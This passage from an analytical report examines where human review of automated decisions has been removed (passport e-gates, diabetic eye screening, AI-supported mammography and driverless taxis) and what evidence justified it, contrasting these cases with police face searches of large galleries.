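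Ordinary casework may not provide enough known errors, so White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into reviewers' lists at work. Police could also insert lists of strangers and make sure no inserted list led to action against anyone. With 500 independent lists of strangers, they could estimate to within about 4 percentage points how often reviewers pick an innocent person. The inserted lists would have to be a small share of the work, because reviewers would look harder for errors than they normally do if errors became common.

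A force could then assign similar lists at random to its current staff, to specially selected examiners, and to examiners who answer before seeing the machine's scores. If the selected examiners rejected many more false matches without also rejecting many more true ones, the force would have good evidence for improving review instead of abandoning it. If the selected examiners approved the wrong faces as often as everyone else, the force should stop treating another look at the photographs as a safeguard and spend the money on finding other evidence.

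## Where review has been removed, and on what evidence

Passport gates, eye-screening software and driverless taxis already act without a person approving each decision. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI replaced one of two radiologists for most women. Beating the average human was rarely a formal requirement. The gates and the eye software had to meet fixed error limits, and the breast-screening trial tested whether the new process was worse than the old one. People still handled some cases.

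### Passport gates

The European limits for passport gates, 0.1 percent for accepting impostors and 5 percent for rejecting genuine travellers, come from *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The limits are fixed numbers, so a gate can meet them without anyone knowing how accurate passport officers are. They are also fairly lenient. Noyes and Hill point out that the recommended limit for accepting impostors with iris recognition is 0.001 percent, a hundred times stricter.

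A lenient limit can still be adequate when few travellers are impostors. If one traveller in 10,000 carried a random stranger's passport, a gate at the 0.1 percent limit would admit one impostor for every ten million travellers. An impostor who borrows his brother's passport, or buys one from a man who looks like him, has a much better chance of getting through.

Frontex advises border agencies not to rely on a vendor's accuracy figures. It recommends that an independent laboratory test the algorithm, and that the agency set the threshold using images from its own gates and check the error rates at least once a year. Frontex also describes a way to measure false matches on live traffic. The system temporarily keeps the last ten passport photographs and compares each new traveller with all of them. Those photographs show other people, so any match is false. About 3,000 travellers would provide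 30,000 comparisons, the minimum Frontex recommends. At a false match rate of 0.1 percent, that would produce about 30 false matches, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third.

This method gives a border agency a regular supply of cases with known answers, which police forces usually lack. But it can't measure how often the gate accepts an impostor who chose a passport because its owner looked like him.

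Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* requires an operator to be present at all times to supervise the gates, because EU law makes border guards responsible for checks at the external border. The operator watches several gates on a screen and can step in, but no longer has to approve each match. Travellers who fail a check generally go to an officer.

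### What British inspectors found

*An inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2022) reports that Britain introduced the gates in 2008 and that they had handled more than 260 million passengers by July 2020. Neal was then the independent inspector of the country's border and immigration services. British rules allow the gates to operate only if one officer is monitoring them and another is ready to deal with rejected passengers.

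The Home Office, the ministry in charge of the border, aimed to keep these referrals below 8 percent of passengers. According to the government's guidance *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, a gate may also refer people because of questions about their documents, eligibility to enter or digital permission to travel, so the referral rate isn't an error rate.

The Home Office gave Neal's inspectors no document showing how often the gates accepted impostors or rejected genuine travellers at the threshold in use, which hadn't changed since 2013. A document about a planned new algorithm gave a predicted false accept rate of "around 0.01% (1 in 100,000 imposter attempts)". But 0.01 percent is 1 in 10,000, so one of the two figures must be wrong by a factor of ten.

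The Home Office had recorded 60 "control breaches" since 2018, in which a gate let a passenger through by mistake. Most were due to gate failures. That is very few compared with the millions of people who used the gates, but the log covers only mistakes that somebody noticed. An impostor who looked enough like the passport's owner to fool the gate wouldn't be in it unless somebody spotted him on the screen.

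Officers at a desk also do more than compare faces, so they can find problems that a more accurate face-matching algorithm would miss. In 2019, Britain opened the gates to visitors from seven more countries, including the United States and Japan. A draft Home Office review later listed fewer counter-terrorism referrals and refusals of entry for these visitors among the consequences. The review didn't establish the causes, and the Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* says there is no current evidence that these visitors pose an increased risk to immigration control. Still, you would expect refusals to fall if officers had been stopping some people because of their answers to questions. Officers at Glasgow Airport told the inspectors that they had identified potential victims of modern slavery by closing the gates for certain high-risk flights and examining every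 passenger.

The remaining human checks also deteriorated. Official guidance recommended that an officer monitor the gates for no more than 30 minutes at a time, and never more than an hour, but staff told inspectors that two or three hours was not uncommon. The Home Office accepted Neal's recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit and reissued its instructions. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) reports that officers at Heathrow, Luton and Stansted were still routinely exceeding the limit in May 2023. At Heathrow, referral desks were empty for long periods. Neal concluded that protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient".

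The inspectors observed only three airports and examined staffing rather than accuracy. But their findings are a warning to any organization that replaces routine review with supervision. The case for the gates depends on having one officer watching the screens and another at the desk, so evidence that the algorithm works isn't enough to justify the gates.

### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina before a patient notices any loss of sight, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images.

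The evidence came from a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. The researchers decided in advance that the system had to detect at least 85 percent of people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and clear at least 82.5 percent of everyone else (its specificity). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded separate, more detailed images of the same people, and the researchers treated its grades as the correct answers.

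Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, sensitivity was 87.2 percent and specificity 90.7 percent. Both figures exceeded their targets, but the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the 85 percent target.

The trial didn't test whether the system was better than the average eye doctor, because no doctors examined the same patients in the usual way. The reading centre was a more demanding standard than an ordinary examination, and the targets set how far the system could fall short of it.

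The two kinds of error have different consequences. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. At the trial's rates, the system would refer 87 of them to a specialist, along with about 84 people who don't have the disease. The specialist would examine everyone referred and could correct the false alarms. The other 13 people with the disease would receive a negative result and advice to return in a year, and no one would review their images in the meantime.

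That may be an acceptable risk, because the disease usually develops slowly and another test a year later offers a second chance to find it in patients who return. Many people with diabetes also miss their recommended eye examinations, so for some patients the alternative to the software is no examination at all. A system could do those patients a lot of good without being as accurate as a specialist. But the trial measured accuracy rather than how many people kept their sight.

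The software's task is also narrow. It checks for one disease in photographs taken for that purpose, and a patient whose images aren't good enough needs to see a specialist. A negative result doesn't mean the eyes are healthy. An eye doctor examining a patient for diabetic damage might notice signs of glaucoma, but this software doesn't check for them.

### Breast-cancer screening

In Sweden's standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial used a form of selective review, although at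 least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

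| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of types other than luminal A, which tends to grow slowly | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are a good outcome to measure because they don't depend on the judgment of the people or software that read the mammogram. If a radiologist and the AI both miss a tumour, it may still grow and be diagnosed later. Some interval cancers weren't visible at screening, but random assignment should divide those about equally between the two groups.

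The trial tested non-inferiority, meaning whether the new process was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher than the standard one. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial passed narrowly. An 18 percent increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women.

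The 12 percent reduction in AusDoc's headline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The improvement in sensitivity is more convincing (p = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' screen-reading work by 44 percent. For about 53,000 women, that is some 47,000 fewer readings than the 106,000 needed when two radiologists read each woman's images.

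The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the other, yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the roughly 80 extra cancers might have caused symptoms only after the two years were over, in which case finding them early could be a benefit. Others might never have caused harm, and those women would have had treatment they didn't need. Distinguishing the two would take longer follow-up.

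MASAI is the best evidence in any of these fields on what happens when an organization removes a human check, because it compared the whole process with and without the change. Comparing the AI with an average radiologist couldn't have shown this. But the trial both removed most second readings and gave the remaining radiologists the AI's help, so it can't separate the two effects. It also used one AI product in one country's screening programme. The researchers think the results could justify using AI in screening, particularly where there are staff shortages, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The results don't show that removing the last radiologist would also be safe.

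### Driverless taxis

Companies usually test a self-driving car with a safety driver at the wheel, who watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. People find it hard to stay attentive when nothing goes wrong for long periods. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away. A driverless taxi has no safety driver. Remote staff can give the car guidance in unclear situations, but they don't approve its ordinary decisions.

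The main evidence for driverless taxis is a comparison with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the taxi company Waymo, analysed 56.7 million driverless miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles*. Compared with people driving in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians.

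An average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so it may be too low a standard. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with two human benchmarks. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than drivers in general, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than people driving newer cars, which have more safety technology. The results were similar for both benchmarks, although neither represents a sober, well-rested professional in a modern car.

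Waymo took part in both studies, but these differences are too large to dismiss for that reason. The studies are less informative about deaths. Americans have roughly one traffic death for every 80 million miles driven, so even 56.7 million miles is too few for a useful comparison.

The two studies show that passengers are probably safer with Waymo than with an average driver. But neither study compared the software alone with the software plus an attentive safety driver, who might have prevented some of the remaining crashes. A safety driver would be expensive and might cause other crashes by taking over unnecessarily. A company could reasonably decide that the benefit doesn't justify the expense and risk, but a comparison with ordinary drivers doesn't measure that benefit.

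Driving involves a much wider range of situations than checking a passport, including some that nobody planned for. However, companies usually find out quickly when something goes wrong. Crashes leave damage, and US regulators have required companies to report them since 2021. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, after the software misjudged how it would move. Both cars ran the same software, so they made the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might have made different ones. Waymo then corrected the error across its whole fleet with a software update.

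Cruise, a rival of Waymo, removed safety drivers from its cars and later brought them back. In April 2023, it announced that its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting over their first million driverless miles. That October in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and later resumed driving with safety drivers. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

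The suspension could have been justified even if Cruise's collision figures were correct. A million miles is too few to reveal rare failures, and an average doesn't show how a car will behave after an unusual crash. Regulators also need to be able to trust a company's reports if those reports are their main way of monitoring driverless cars.

### From one comparison to an open search

None of these systems searches a large gallery for someone who may not be in it, as police searches often do. At the highest false-match rate Frontex allows for border gates, each police search of a gallery of one million people would return about 1,000 wrong matches.

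The EU sets separate targets for face verification and for searches in its Entry/Exit System, which records visitors from outside the EU. For face verification, the system must reject fewer than 1 percent of genuine travellers at a false match rate of 0.05 percent. Biometric Update's *EU sets biometric standards for entry exit system* also reports targets for searches that use fingerprints, either alone or together with a face, at a false positive identification rate of 0.1 percent. The EU agency that runs the system measures its performance at least monthly.

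Britain's newest passport gates may come closer to a search. Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK’s new contactless e-gates* (2026) reports that UK airports began introducing gates in October 2026 that let eligible travellers through without showing a passport. In an earlier trial at Manchester Airport, the gates matched British travellers' faces with government databases (Biometric Update's *UK completes passport-free border trial with biometric e-gates*). The head of Border Force said the trial had "considerably reduced" processing times, but faster gates aren't necessarily more accurate. Matching gets harder as the system compares each traveller with more people. A list of passengers due to land that afternoon would contain far fewer lookalikes than a database of everyone with a British passport.

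Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, measured how gallery size affects face recognition accuracy at airports. They simulated 567 flights, each with a gallery of 420 expected passengers, then repeated the test with galleries of 42,000, about the number of people who might pass through an airport checkpoint. They set the threshold so that only 1 in 3,333 searches for people outside the gallery would return a match. The table shows the percentage of genuine travellers that each of four algorithms missed.

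| Algorithm | 420 people, several photographs of many of them | 420 people, one photograph each | 42,000 people, one photograph each |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs, 2021 | 0.02% | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Idemia, 2021 | 0.02% | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| CloudWalk, 2021 | 0.03% | 0.18% | 0.43% |
| NEC, 2018 | 0.99% | 1.29% | 1.78% |

By the simple gallery-size formula, the smaller galleries needed a false match rate of about 1 in 1.4 million, and the larger ones about 1 in 140 million. The best algorithms achieved this while missing fewer than 1 percent of genuine travellers, so automated search can work well in a gallery of limited size. But nearly everyone who approaches a boarding gate is supposed to be on the flight and cooperates with the camera. If the software misses someone, airline staff can check their documents. Grother and colleagues also warn that their images may not represent those taken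 at a working airport.

A police search usually lacks these advantages, and its mistakes are harder to discover. A crash is obvious, and a missed breast cancer often shows up within two years, but the police may never learn that they dismissed the culprit or pursued an innocent person. A false match at a passport gate lets the wrong person through, while one in a police search can send someone to jail who was innocent and nowhere near the camera.
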